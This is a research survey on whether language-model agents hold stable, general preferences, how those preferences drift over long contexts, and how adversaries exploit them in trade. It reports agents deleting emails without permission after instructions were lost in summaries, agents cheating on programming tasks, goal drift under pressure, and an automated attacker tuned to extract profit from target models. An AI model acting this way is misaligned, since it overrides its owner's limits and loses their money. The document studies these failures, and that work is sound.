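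An owner can predict the agent's behavior in a new task only if the preferences themselves carry over. If they don't, a trader may be able to buy a gamble from the agent when it is described as an investment and sell it back at a higher price when it is described as a grocery delivery, much as the trader in the earlier example did with two descriptions of one token.

### One ranking for 500 outcomes

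The best evidence for general preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, receiving $5,000 or physicists discovering a new particle. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes by answering "A" or "B". Each model saw a given pair 20 times, ten in each order.

The researchers fitted a random utility model to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_x, so the probability of choosing x over y is

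P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes not used in the fitting, compared with 50 percent for simulated random answers. Predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes.

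These results are broader than those from budget tasks, because a single ranking covers money, science and politics. But the models always answered the same kind of question. A ranking that predicts the next choice between A and B may not predict how an agent will negotiate. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that how a model is questioned affects the measured gap between the values it endorses and the choices it makes in context. They particularly criticize forcing models to choose between two options.

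### A test with seven-step ladders

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each outcome to form a seven-step ladder. A ladder about press freedom, for instance, might run from a country where every newspaper issue needs a permit to one where courts protect reporters and their sources. People and another model checked the ladders, and 100 remained.

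Each model compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, one for each combination of ladder and statement. A curve shows how often each of the ladder's seven steps beat the statement, and it passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

| Model | Curves that pass, reasoning off | Curves that pass, reasoning on |
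|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60 percent of the time without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

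Disagreement about which steps were better did not cause the models' failures. When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the higher one 99 percent of the time, even without reasoning. Its preferences could therefore form a cycle: A over B, B over an improved A, and the improved A over A.

The test is strict, however, because a drop from ten wins in 20 to nine is enough for a whole curve to fail. The models did much better on less strict measures. On average, the closest curve that never falls accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in win rates, and position on the ladder helped predict new choices for about 95 percent of ladders.

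The two studies' figures may therefore be closer than their conclusions. Suppose the win rate has an 8 percent chance of falling at each of the six places on a ladder where it can fall. That is roughly the error rate of Mazeika and colleagues' predictions for GPT-4o. If falls were independent, only 0.92⁶, or 61 percent, of curves would pass. The average in the ladder test was 59.5 percent. The two error rates measure different things, so this only illustrates how a small rate of local mistakes can produce many failed curves.

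The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that preferred the fixed statement to all seven steps would pass without showing that it noticed any improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, so its high pass rate may partly reflect comparisons that were never close.

It is unclear how much the failures would cost an agent in trade. Ajayi and colleagues observe that win rates were usually near 0 or 1. This might reflect strong preferences that contradict each other, or it might reflect near-indifference, which can be hidden by running the models at temperature 0, as they did. A nearly indifferent agent will pay only small fees.

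Consistency in one domain is a poor guide to consistency in another, even when the format stays the same. With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 39 percent on ladders about personal freedom. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 100 percent on life and species to 47 percent on religion.

### From lotteries to advice

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) comes closest to testing whether money tasks predict realistic behavior. It covers 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model chose between lotteries and sure payments, for example, between a 50 percent chance of $10 and a guaranteed $4. The smallest sure payment a model preferred to a lottery showed how much it disliked risk. The models also answered survey questions about their willingness to take risks.

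The researchers then gave the models real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. Another model compared the answers and judged which advice was riskier. The researchers kept only the 29 models that were competent and reliable enough on all the tests, so that they wouldn't mistake noise for preference.

Models that took more risk in lotteries did not give riskier advice. The lottery questions also asked for advice, so the difference between choosing for oneself and advising someone else does not explain this. Survey answers did predict the advice, with each additional point on a seven-point scale raising the chance that a model would recommend the riskier option by about 5 percentage points.

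Scores from two separate sets of lotteries were positively correlated, which suggests that the lotteries measured something stable. The models seem to have had risk preferences about lotteries that did not extend to careers and relationships. But the study covered only 29 models, and their scores varied little, so it could have missed a weak connection. Trading is also more like a lottery than like career advice, so lottery choices might predict an agent's trades better than they predicted its advice.

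People showed a similar pattern, so the failure of lottery choices to predict advice is not peculiar to language models. In one experiment, 254 people wrote down two dilemmas from their own lives and rated pairs of AI-written answers. Their survey responses predicted whether they preferred riskier advice, but their lottery choices, some of which paid real money, did not. In another experiment, 293 people wrote advice for others, and neither measure predicted how risky that advice was.

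Researchers have better reasons to trust some of these measures with people than with models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* cites human studies in which such measures gave repeatable scores and predicted choices with real stakes. If a model gives repeatable scores, researchers can't assume that those scores also predict its choices with real stakes.

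### Generous in surveys, selfish in games

The same paper, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tests whether money allocation predicts behavior in games. Axel Abels and two colleagues gave three open-weight models 15 tasks that measure concern for other people, equality and the environment. Some were budget tasks in which a model divided money between itself and someone else, much like the ones Chen and colleagues used.

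The models then played three games for up to five rounds against a scripted partner. In a public goods game, each player could give up tokens to raise the pair's total earnings. In a collective-risk game, the players could lose money if their combined contributions were too small. In a common-pool game, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse. The instructions described exactly how the partner would behave.

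Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with one utility function. Apart from its scale, it is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + vE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights m, q and v measure how much money, equality and the environment matter. The number a is the partner's share of the weight on money, so an agent with a = 0 cares only about its own earnings, and one with a = 0.5 cares equally about both players' earnings.

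In the 15 tasks, all three models had values of a near 0.5. In the games, the values were near 0. A simple public goods game shows how much this matters. Suppose contributing a token costs the model 1, returns 0.6 to it and gives 0.8 to its partner. Ignoring equality and the environment, each contributed token changes the model's utility in proportion to

(1 − a)(−0.4) + a(0.8) = 1.2a − 0.4.

The model should contribute everything if a is above one third and nothing if it is below. The preferences from the budget tasks and those from the games therefore predict opposite choices.

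The gap persisted in the final round, when the models had no later moves to consider, so poor planning does not explain it. The researchers offer no definite explanation. Perhaps a repeated game with a partner leads a model to act in its own interest, while a one-off allocation leads it to be fair.

Other research suggests that presentation affects generosity. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favored equal splits when they alone decided how to divide money. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than that of people in similar experiments. But reframing the task, for instance by hiding its social context, moved the models toward maximizing their own payoff.

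The change from generosity to selfishness may be good for an owner worried about losses, because an agent that cared as much about a stranger's money as about its owner's would be easy to take advantage of. But no one could have predicted the direction of the change from the budget tasks, and it might be different in another setting.

### Better predictions from one game to another

Behavior in one game was more useful for predicting behavior in another. For this test, Abels and colleagues gave the AI models instructions describing 23 sets of priorities, such as caring only about one's own money. They fitted a model of each agent's preferences and habits in one game, then used that model to predict the agent's choices in the others.

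In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those that assumed the agent followed its instructions perfectly. The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both of the other games. The estimated preferences agreed better between games than between the games and the 15 tasks, especially for money and the environment.

This doesn't prove that the agents had general preferences of their own. They received the same instructions in each game, which could have produced much of the agreement. The fitted models also included habits, such as repeating the previous move, that could carry over without any shared preference.

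Even explicit instructions had different effects in different games. Under instructions to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the common-pool game. An owner would learn more from watching an agent in a similar task than from a questionnaire, but would still need to check how it behaves in the task that matters.

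### Whether a preferred reward improves the work

A model's preferences might also affect how hard it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between outcomes in four areas, including countries and public policies. They used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility ranking for each model in each area. These rankings predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average.

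The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. Three other models judged which version was better, without knowing the outcomes.

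| Difference between the two prompts | Version expected to win | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome the sponsor would fund | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Whether the prompt urged the model to do its best | With urging | 76.8% |
| Description of the model's skill | "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Whether the sponsor would fund something harmful | No funded outcome | 59.5% |

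The effect of preferred outcomes on performance was indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Urging the model to do its best produced a clear improvement in 25 of them, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not entirely ignore the consequences in the prompt.

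A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *do llms have desires* questioned whether the rewards were important enough, since saving people might motivate a model even if the choice between a panda and a person does not. A reply acknowledged that it is hard to make the stakes convincing in an essay task without hinting at what the researchers want. Zhou and Ackerman also measured effort, which limits what their results show about trading. An agent that writes equally good essays for every cause could still choose consistently when someone offers it a swap.

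Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found a difference between models' choices and their effort. They measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the models for donation advice in separate sessions. The advice followed the rankings closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked lower.

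This is strong evidence that preferences can carry over to a similar task. But choosing who receives a donation is very similar to choosing a preferred recipient, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The models' preferences among recipients had a much weaker effect when the models had to answer reading questions to win money for a recipient. Two models were more accurate when working for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. Another showed some evidence of the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. Longer tasks that required web searches or computer security work showed no effect, though these tests used only ten recipients and could have missed a small one.

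*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. In one experiment, how long models persisted with an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Preferences may therefore affect an agent's effort in some tasks and not in others. This matters for trading because an agent has to look for good prices as well as accept or refuse offers, and its owner can lose money if it stops looking too soon.

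### Information about the better action

An agent may also choose badly even when its model contains information about which action is better. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two environments. In one, an agent had to find its way across a small grid while seeing only the neighboring squares. In the other, WebShop, it had to buy a product that matched a customer's request.

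On the grid, the researchers calculated the value of the possible actions from the shortest remaining path to the goal. In WebShop, they estimated it by letting the agent continue 40 times from each product link and recording how well it did. They then trained a probe, a simple mathematical function that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts which action has the higher value.

| Model | Grid: probe right, agent wrong | WebShop: probe right, agent wrong |
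|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 39.8% |

On the grid, there were almost no cases where the agent was right and the probe was wrong. In WebShop, this happened in roughly 8 to 13 percent of cases. Some agents on the grid also kept moving back and forth between the same squares, although they had already seen a better route.

The probe's success doesn't prove that the agent knew the better action in any ordinary sense. The researchers trained the probe with answers the agent didn't have, and a model can contain information in a form it doesn't use. But changing the agents' internal activity in a way associated with higher-value actions improved their choices. In one WebShop test, this raised Qwen2.5 32B's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1.

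These values concern progress toward an assigned goal, so the study does not test whether preferences carry over between domains. It does show that a budget task can mislead in another way, since an agent could have the right goal and represent the relevant facts, yet still buy the wrong product during a longer task. The three models are relatively old and small, and the gap may differ in the models that owners use today.

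### Telling an agent what to prefer

An owner could try to avoid the problem by stating her preferences in the instructions for the new task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such instructions in medical diagnosis. A model first estimated the probability p that a patient had a disease. In a separate session, it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

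Suppose a false alarm costs c_FP and a missed disease costs c_FN. If deferring is not an option, a model that minimizes expected cost should diagnose the disease when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent. The researchers used a model's probabilities and decisions to estimate the penalties that best explained its behavior, including a penalty for deferring. They allowed for noise with the same softmax formula that describes how a language model chooses tokens.

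The tests covered GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with a fixed set of costs. All of the models had difficulty describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different costs when instructed to. The costs inferred from their decisions described their actions much better than their stated preferences did.

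A trading agent might have the same difficulty with an instruction to weigh a $100 loss three times as heavily as a missed $100 gain. Its owner could check by estimating the ratio from the agent's trades instead of asking it whether it understood.

Instructions can also change a model's preferences more than the owner intends. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a pattern of internal activity in two models that tracks their choices between tasks across a range of prompts. However, a model's preferences could differ radically when it adopted another persona. A model can therefore use the same internal mechanism to choose in different roles and still make different choices.

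### The missing comparison with trading losses

None of these studies relates a model's budget-task score to the money it later loses in trade, and apparently no other published study does. The comparison would be difficult among large models, because scores as close as those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 can hardly predict which model will lose more.

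## Preference drift over long contexts

A budget task could fail to predict trading losses because it is short. A typical task has 25 brief rounds, and related tests often start a new context for each question, whereas an agent at work accumulates thousands of tokens of its own actions, their results and other people's messages. The agent's preferences have drifted if that text changes what its choices favor without adding new instructions or relevant facts. The agent could score 1 on a budget task both before and after the drift, and only checking both sets of choices together could reveal the change.

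### Buying early and selling late

Suppose an agent values an item at 60 early in a session and at 40 later. A trader first sells it the item for 55, then buys it back for 45 after the valuation has dropped. As with the token sold under two descriptions, each offer is better than the agent's valuation at the time, so the agent accepts both and ends up 10 poorer.

The trader in the token example could switch descriptions at will, but here the trader has to wait for the valuation to fall. If it stays at 40, the trade works only once. The trade works again if the valuation returns to 60, and a fresh session might reset it by removing the text that caused the drift. An agent that drifts every day and restarts every night could lose 10 a day.

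The trader also has to predict or cause the direction of the change. If the valuation rises to 80 instead, a trader who sold at 55 and needs the item back must pay at least 80 and loses at least 25. Present bias is easier to exploit in this respect because it is a fixed preference that the trader can learn in advance.

### Changes that are not drift

An agent that buys something for 55 and later sells it for 45 loses 10, but both trades can be sensible even if its preferences haven't drifted. If it buys a token and then reads that hackers have emptied the issuer's reserves, it may be right to accept the lower price. If it buys a van for one delivery, it may value the van at 60 before the delivery and 40 afterward, because it no longer needs it. The agent's owner may also write after the purchase that she has changed her mind about the token.

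An owner could separate drift from these cases by giving a fresh copy of the model the current facts: holdings, prices, news and her latest instructions. If the copy also values the item at 40, those facts explain the change. If it values the item at 60, the rest of the history is responsible. Deciding which facts are relevant is the difficult part of this test.

The copy must also be doing the same task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. The prompts were short, so a change of task can shift preferences even without a long context.

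### Drift from an assigned goal

Most experiments measure whether an agent keeps pursuing an assigned goal, which is narrower than preference drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set a goal, such as minimizing the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each quarter the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks. Some stocks served the assigned goal and the others served a competing one, such as profit. News articles and emails from unhappy investors pushed the agent toward the competing goal but never ordered it to switch.

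The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent puts into the right stocks. If the share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. After 30 quarters, agents whose goal was to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents whose goal was to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Stronger instructions, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

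In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, some of which had profit phases of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

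Arike and colleagues also measured drift by inaction, which is the share of the high-emission stock that the agent had failed to sell by the end. These scores were consistently higher than those for purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. Inaction would obstruct the buy-early, sell-late trade, because the trader needs the agent to sell, but it still leaves the owner with stocks she told the agent to get rid of.

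### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models released up to late 2025. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stuck to the goal of maximizing profit through 30 quarters of pressure, with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the models the history of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted and let them manage its fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

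When the inherited history included a temporary goal that had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently fully recovered. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

Some of this may be misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini did noticeably worse when the instructions did not say that the budget included existing holdings. The inherited history in the pressure test also came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, and the effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents chose the order in which patients saw a doctor. Still, an owner who switches to a better model may well keep the old log. A log can protect an agent from a money pump by showing it what it has given up, but it can also pass on a previous model's mistakes.

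Neither experiment shows that a model's own preferences changed. A model might favor low emissions all along, follow an instruction to maximize profit for a while, and then give that instruction less weight. The larger drift away from profit in the first experiment fits this account, although Arike and colleagues note that the messages pushing in the two directions may not have been equally persuasive. A trader can profit from either kind of change, because only the agent's choices matter. The difference matters to the owner, because repeating an instruction may help an agent that has stopped following it but can't restore a preference the instruction never mentioned.

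### Whether drift levels off

If an agent's valuation kept falling, the possible loss on each item would keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at an equilibrium. They gave smaller models and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities that each assigned to possible next tokens. If q is the smaller model's distribution and p is GPT-4.1's, their measure at each turn is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

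D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They then fitted the change from one turn to the next with

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t.

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the balance point is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the balance point was 20.4.

These figures come from an eight-turn task in which the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a fixed format while the user made conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Reminding the model of the original rules lowered the fitted balance to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version. In a separate test, models played customers of shops and airlines. Two reminders of the customer's goal reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent.

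The results are better evidence that divergence did not grow steadily than that some force pulls it back. If D varied randomly around a constant average, independently of the previous turn, the fit would give a b of about −1 and a balance equal to that average. For the 70B model, b was −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. For the 8B model with reminders, b was −2.44, which makes the balance unstable. Under the fitted equation, a value 1 above the balance would be followed by one 1.44 below it, then one about 2.1 above it.

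Divergence from GPT-4.1 also includes differences in style, so it doesn't show what a model would buy or sell. Whether an agent's valuations settle over a thousand trades is still unknown. If they settled, at 40 in the earlier example, the trader could take less than 20 per item in each session.

### One now or two at the end

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or keep waiting. If it waited through all 20 steps, it received two. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the agent waited to the end in 82.4 percent of runs and took the single marshmallow at the first step in 6.2 percent.

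An agent that takes the marshmallow immediately may just prefer one now to two later, and it has not drifted. Giving up late is harder to justify, because the reward for waiting is still two marshmallows and the remaining wait is shorter. The present bias described earlier doesn't explain giving up late, because an agent with that bias would weigh the two marshmallows the same way at every step.

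However, random slips could explain the failures after the first step, since an average chance of about 0.7 percent per step of taking the marshmallow would account for all of them. Drift would be a better explanation if that chance rose over time. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second cluster of failures late in the task, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly at the start.

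The agent's assigned persona had a much larger effect. Compared with an adult persona, the odds of taking the marshmallow at any given step were 8.7 times as high for a child and 5.6 times as high for a senior. A model playing a child who craves marshmallows may eat one because it suits the role, so these runs reveal little about the model's own patience. Seeing what other agents did barely changed how often agents gave up.

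### Changing views without an assigned goal

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to a test of preference drift, reported in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their positions on political questions, gave them up to 80,000 words of political writing to read, and asked again. They did not tell the models to keep or change their views. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a political position. After the reading, 23.3 percent of Grok 4's choices and 10.1 percent of GPT-5's changed.

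Deliberate persuasion had a larger effect on GPT-5. In a separate test about moral dilemmas and safety, it changed 72.7 percent of its stated positions after ten rounds in which another model presented it with relevant information.

A good argument is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, so these changes are not all drift. To check for this, Geng and colleagues masked up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question. This did not consistently reduce the changes, which suggests that the models were responding to more than a few relevant facts. But most of a book remains after 200 sentences are masked, including much of its general argument. The experiment also measured political positions, and none of the experiments here tracked what an agent would pay for the same item over a long session, so the fall from 60 to 40 remains hypothetical.

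### Imitation, dilution and lost instructions

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for drift: the agent imitates its earlier actions, the original instruction becomes a smaller part of a growing context, or a summary omits the instruction. The evidence is strongest for the first and third, although omitting the instruction causes a failure of memory rather than a change in preferences.

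Imitation is a plausible cause of the drift because language models are good at continuing patterns, and an agent that has bought high-emission stocks for 30 quarters has 30 examples of doing so in its context. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, and drift was much lower in almost every case, so context length alone doesn't explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies, as it would if imitation were the cause. But most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

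The inherited histories are stronger evidence. The newer models did not drift over 30 quarters of their own history, but several of them did after receiving 30 quarters of GPT-4o-mini's history. The length and pressure were similar, so the difference must come from what the history contained or from the portfolio that came with it.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that as the context grew, small models put more attention weight on their own earlier replies and less on their instructions. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Periodically deleting most of the history raised Qwen3-8B's average score across eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. Adding a summary of the deleted text gave almost the same score, 68.8, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the deletion. These scores measure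 success at tasks such as navigating a maze, not whether preferences stay stable.

Imitation may also begin quickly. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a series of yes-or-no judgments, most with the same answer, followed by a new item. The earlier judgments shifted the new answer by about five percentage points on average, and five of them had as much effect as fifty. Temkit says the shift was toward the earlier answers, but under the paper's formula the reported negative score would mean a shift away from them, so the direction needs checking before anyone relies on it.

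The evidence for dilution is mixed. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that LLaMA2-7B's attention to its instructions dropped from turn to turn alongside drift, but does not claim that the drop caused the drift. The repeated-token test counts against dilution, though a single repeated token may be unusually easy for a model to ignore. With realistic text, distance does seem to matter. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models followed users' stated preferences less well as conversations grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same total length, they did worse when unrelated sessions separated the preference from the question.

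An instruction can also disappear from the context. When an agent's context is nearly full, the program running it usually has a model summarize the session, then replaces the original text with the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for permission before deleting any. It deleted nothing before the summary in any of 100 sessions. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the unauthorized deletions to 13 sessions, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in the context.

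Across a wider set of tests, the summaries kept an average of 17 percent of such rules. In many of those tests, the researchers joined unrelated conversations together and inserted a rule into them, which may have made the rule look unimportant. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries of real programming sessions kept 81 percent of users' requirements. The summaries lost 6 percent of requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

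They also gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted far fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the omissions can't explain why they began.

Summaries tend to omit rules like a trading agent's spending limit. Suppose the owner forbids the agent to pay more than 50 for an item that the agent values at 60. If a summary omits the limit, the agent may buy the item for 55, even though its preferences haven't changed. The owner can reduce this risk by storing the limit separately and adding it back after every summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a program that did this automatically, and it preserved more than 90 percent of the rules in their three main settings.

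## What happens when language models trade against an adversary

An agent can overpay even if its preferences haven't changed. It may have lost its spending limit, miscalculated, given in too soon or believed a lie. When a language model loses money in an experiment, the loss is evidence about its preferences only if researchers can rule out these causes.

### Four causes of a bad trade

| Cause | Example | What would have prevented the loss |
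|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent preferences | The agent buys a token for 12 and sells it back for 10, though nothing has changed | A stable valuation |
| Incoherent or false beliefs | It miscalculates and pays 12 for a token that will pay 10 | A correct calculation |
| Weak bargaining | It values a token at 15 and pays 12, though the seller would have taken 8 | A counteroffer |
| Deception | It pays 12 for a token that will pay 10, because the seller said 15 | A check of the seller's claim |

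Only inconsistent preferences produce a money pump in the strict sense. The dean in *Money-Pump Arguments* collects $60 without telling the academic anything false about the contracts. A budget task also tests only for inconsistent preferences, because its prices are accurate and nobody argues with the agent.

An owner can often identify the cause of a loss by repeating the trade with the facts corrected. An agent that had miscalculated or believed a lie should now refuse, but one with cyclic preferences would accept again. If the trade left the agent worse off than refusing would have, weak bargaining alone can't explain the loss, because an agent that bargains badly still gains something from the deal.

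### Pumps built from a model's answers

The most direct work on money pumps against language models is a 2025 conference paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper. Andrews says they observe that a trader can exploit models by building Dutch books from their incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. The paper therefore covers two of the four causes.

A money pump is easier to construct on paper than to run, because a model that can see its earlier swaps may refuse the next one. Neither Andrews's description nor the paper's abstract mentions a model making the trades or how much it lost. The Dutch-book profits that Andrews and Sarkar report are also calculations.

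The abstract, in the philosopher Kipper's online list *publications by type*, also describes a repair. A "rationality layer" samples the model's answers many times and treats contradictory answers like votes from different people. It derives one coherent set of probabilities from the samples. For preferences, it finds the majority answer for each pair of options. If the majorities form a cycle, a voting rule breaks it by repeatedly dividing the options into a higher and a lower group. Each time, it looks for the split that the majorities support most strongly, known as a maximum cut.

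Suppose the layer queries each pair ten times. A beats B 9 to 1, B beats C 8 to 2, and C beats A 6 to 4, so the margins are 8, 6 and 2. One simple version of the rule scores a split by adding the margins that agree with it and subtracting those that contradict it.

| Higher group | Lower group | Support for the split |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| A and B | C | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| A and C | B | 8 − 6 = 2 |

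The other three splits have negative support, so A comes first. B beats C within the lower group, so the final ranking is A, B, C. The agent now refuses to give up A for C, even though six of its ten answers favored C, so the trader cannot complete the cycle of trades.

If the layer draws new samples in every session and the votes are close, the ranking may change between sessions, and a trader could exploit the difference. The layer can also fail to recognize an item under another name, as a log of past trades can. It can't help an agent that ranks its options sensibly but believes a false description of one of them.

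A trader may not find many cycles to exploit. Song and colleagues found few in Llama models' choices between gambles. A real adversary would probably try other methods first.

### An opponent that keeps whatever pays

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an opponent that could use any method. It played four economic games against six models, and its only measure of success was its own profit.

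In one game, ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 units. A deal costs each player 30 units, so a player who receives 50 earns 20, and the two players together earn 40. If they fail to agree within ten turns, both earn zero, so a player who accepts less than 30 units would have done better to walk away.

The attacker was always GPT-5.2, but a program rewrote its instructions over five rounds. In each round, the program wrote three variants of every set of instructions it had kept, tested them against the target and kept the four most profitable. It had no list of known attacks, and nobody judged whether the messages were honest. The researchers then played 20 games with the original instructions and 20 with the best ones.

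| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

GPT-OSS-120B's results did not vary, so it evidently accepted 5 units out of 100 in every game. The attacker made the least profit against GPT-5.2, but that figure makes GPT-5.2 look more resistant than it was. For the other five models, the two players' profits under attack add up to 40, as they should if every game ends in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which implies a deal in only 65 percent of games. When GPT-5.2 did agree to a deal, it lost about 20 units on average, much more than Kimi-K2, and the attacker gained about 60.

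The attacker's profit rose in the other three games too.

| Game | Attacker's profit before the search | After | Most it could earn without leaving the target worse off than if it had refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing 100 units | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 | 40 |
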